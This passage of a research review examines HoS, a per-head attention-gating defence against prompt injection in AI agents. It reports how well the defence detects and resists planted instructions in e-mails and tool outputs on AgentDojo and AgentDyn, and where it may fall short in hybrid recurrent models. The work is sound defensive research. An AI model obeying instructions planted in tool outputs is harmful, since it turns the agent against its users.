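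Perhaps the minority help the model notice attacks. To find out, the team used a test from Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian in which an assistant summarises e-mails and flags any suspicious content. They ran GPT-OSS with all its gates, with only the gates of the heads that turn away from untrusted text, and with only the gates of those that turn towards it:

| Active gates | Planted instruction flagged | Planted instruction obeyed |
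|---|---|---|
| None | 11.03% | 0.86% |
| Heads that turn away | 3.60% | 0.31% |
| Heads that turn towards | 28.20% | 0.32% |
| All | 3.11% | 0.37% |

The minority's gates alone made the model flag planted instructions about two and a half times as often. This supports the team's explanation and is good evidence that the direction of a head's gate matters, but it is weaker evidence that these heads specialise in detecting attacks. Any increase in attention to the e-mails might help the model notice something odd, and the team did not try the same increase on an equal number of random heads. The model obeyed planted instructions so rarely, even without gates, that the last column shows little about resistance.

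With all the gates active, the model flagged only 3.1 per cent of planted instructions, fewer than with no defence, so adding the minority's gates to the majority's did not improve detection. The training examples may be partly responsible, because they reward the model for doing the user's task and never for reporting an attack. SecAlign has a similar side effect. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's own test, Llama flagged 89.8 per cent of planted instructions without a defence and 54.6 per cent with SecAlign.

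A developer who wants warnings of attacks as well as resistance to them could run the model a second time with only the minority's gates active, but this check would still catch only 28.2 per cent of attacks.

The gates show where an intervention helps, but they don't show what the heads did before it. A gate multiplies whatever attention a head already gives, so even a very low gate changes almost nothing in a head that rarely attends to tool outputs. To learn what the heads originally did, researchers would have to compare the gates with each head's attention share in the undefended model and then ablate the heads. The two groups may also have no natural boundary, since the team simply divided the heads at zero.

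The gates also affect how the model represents the source of a text. Role probes like those Ye and colleagues developed identified tool outputs more accurately in GPT-OSS with HoS, and planted instructions looked less like a user's words. However, the team trained new probes for the HoS model with the gates active, so the probes could have learned to recognise traces the gates leave in the activations. The result is therefore not independent evidence that the model understands roles better.

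### One limit for every head

If heads did not differ in how they should treat untrusted text, a single limit for all of them would work as well. The team tried this in GPT-OSS by multiplying every head's weight on untrusted tokens by the same factor before the softmax rescaled the total. The table compares the results, during attacks, with three versions of HoS:

| Limit | AgentDojo, tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn, tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded |
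|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 23.8% | 47.3% | 38.2% |
| Same for all heads, 0.24 | 60.8% | 11.1% | 50.5% | 24.3% |
| Same for all heads, 0.09 | 50.8% | 1.5% | 31.6% | 5.0% |
| Same for all heads, 0.04 | 22.6% | Below 0.4% | 2.7% | Below 0.4% |
| HoS, mildest | 64.6% | 3.4% | 50.2% | 8.9% |
| HoS, second strongest | 61.8% | 1.7% | 45.9% | 3.9% |
| HoS, strongest | 59.6% | 1.1% | 38.8% | 0.9% |

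A shared limit with a factor of 0.24 roughly halved successful attacks on AgentDojo, and the agent even completed more tasks than with no limit. But when the shared limit was tightened until attacks succeeded as rarely as with HoS, the agent completed far fewer tasks, especially on AgentDyn.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that learning a separate gate for each head is important. The comparison supports this, but it changes two other things. The shared limit was fixed rather than trained. It also applied when the tokens of a tool output attended to one another, which could have damaged the model's reading of the output, whereas HoS has separate gates for that attention. A cleaner test would shuffle the learned gates among the heads, keeping their values but breaking the match between each gate and its head.

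A model can also learn a shared limit during training. *Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) adds one learned table of attention biases that applies to every head and layer, and reports attack success rates near zero on four collections of attacks. The method also marks each token's source in its starting vector and fine-tunes the model in two stages, so the result does not show how much the shared table contributes.

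Their labels are closer to the division between external and own tokens, with separate labels for the operator's instructions, the model's own text, the user's input and outside content. The table strongly reduces attention from the model's own text to outside content but barely changes its attention to the user's input. Giving HoS the same four labels would require 81,920 numbers in Llama and would show which heads benefit from treating the model's own text differently.

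### Models with recurrent layers

HoS needs heads that assign a separate weight to each earlier token. Many newer models are hybrids that replace some attention layers with recurrent layers, which compress everything read so far into a fixed-size memory and so have no weights on individual tokens for a gate to reduce. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) names Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super 120B-A12B as large hybrids.

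This could be a serious gap, because instructions may act mainly through the recurrent memory. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.5-4B, in which three of every four layers are recurrent, and Falcon-H1-3B, which runs attention and recurrence side by side. After each model read a text, they erased either its recurrent memory or the keys and values stored for attention, then asked it a question.

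With only the stored keys and values, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their normal accuracy at looking up items in the text, but they could not look up any with only the recurrent memory. When instructed to answer in a particular language, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their normal accuracy with only the recurrent memory, but accuracy was about 1 per cent with only the keys and values. With only the keys and values, a model could name the language it was supposed to use and still answer in English.

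Erasing one memory leaves the model in an unnatural state, which might explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent memory from another. Each text contained a different small dictionary and a request for a different language. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the model answered with the word from the first text in the language requested in the second.

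In a hybrid agent, then, gates on the attention layers might limit what the model can quote from a tool output without limiting how a planted instruction changes its behaviour. Nobody appears to have tested this. Afendulev and colleagues used small models and instructions about language and persona, not commands to call a tool. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) supports the broader difference between the two layer types in Qwen3.5, where removing attention harmed question answering from a text more than removing the recurrent layers did, and the reverse was true for predicting ordinary text.

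*Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) provides some evidence about actions from G0.5, a hybrid robot model that writes a short plan and then a series of tokens that move its arms. When the researchers forced the plan and the choice of arm to name the wrong hand, the robot reached with that hand in 9 per cent of 35 cases. Adding the recurrent memory from a prompt that named that hand raised the figure to 60 per cent, while adding the prompt's keys and values raised it only to 17 per cent. The result may not carry over to agents that call tools in writing, because the model that G0.5 probably started from mostly followed its written plan on a text task.

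Developers could extend HoS to recurrent layers by limiting how strongly each untrusted token changes the memory. This limit would apply when the model reads the token, so unlike an attention gate, it could not depend on the label of the position that later uses the information.
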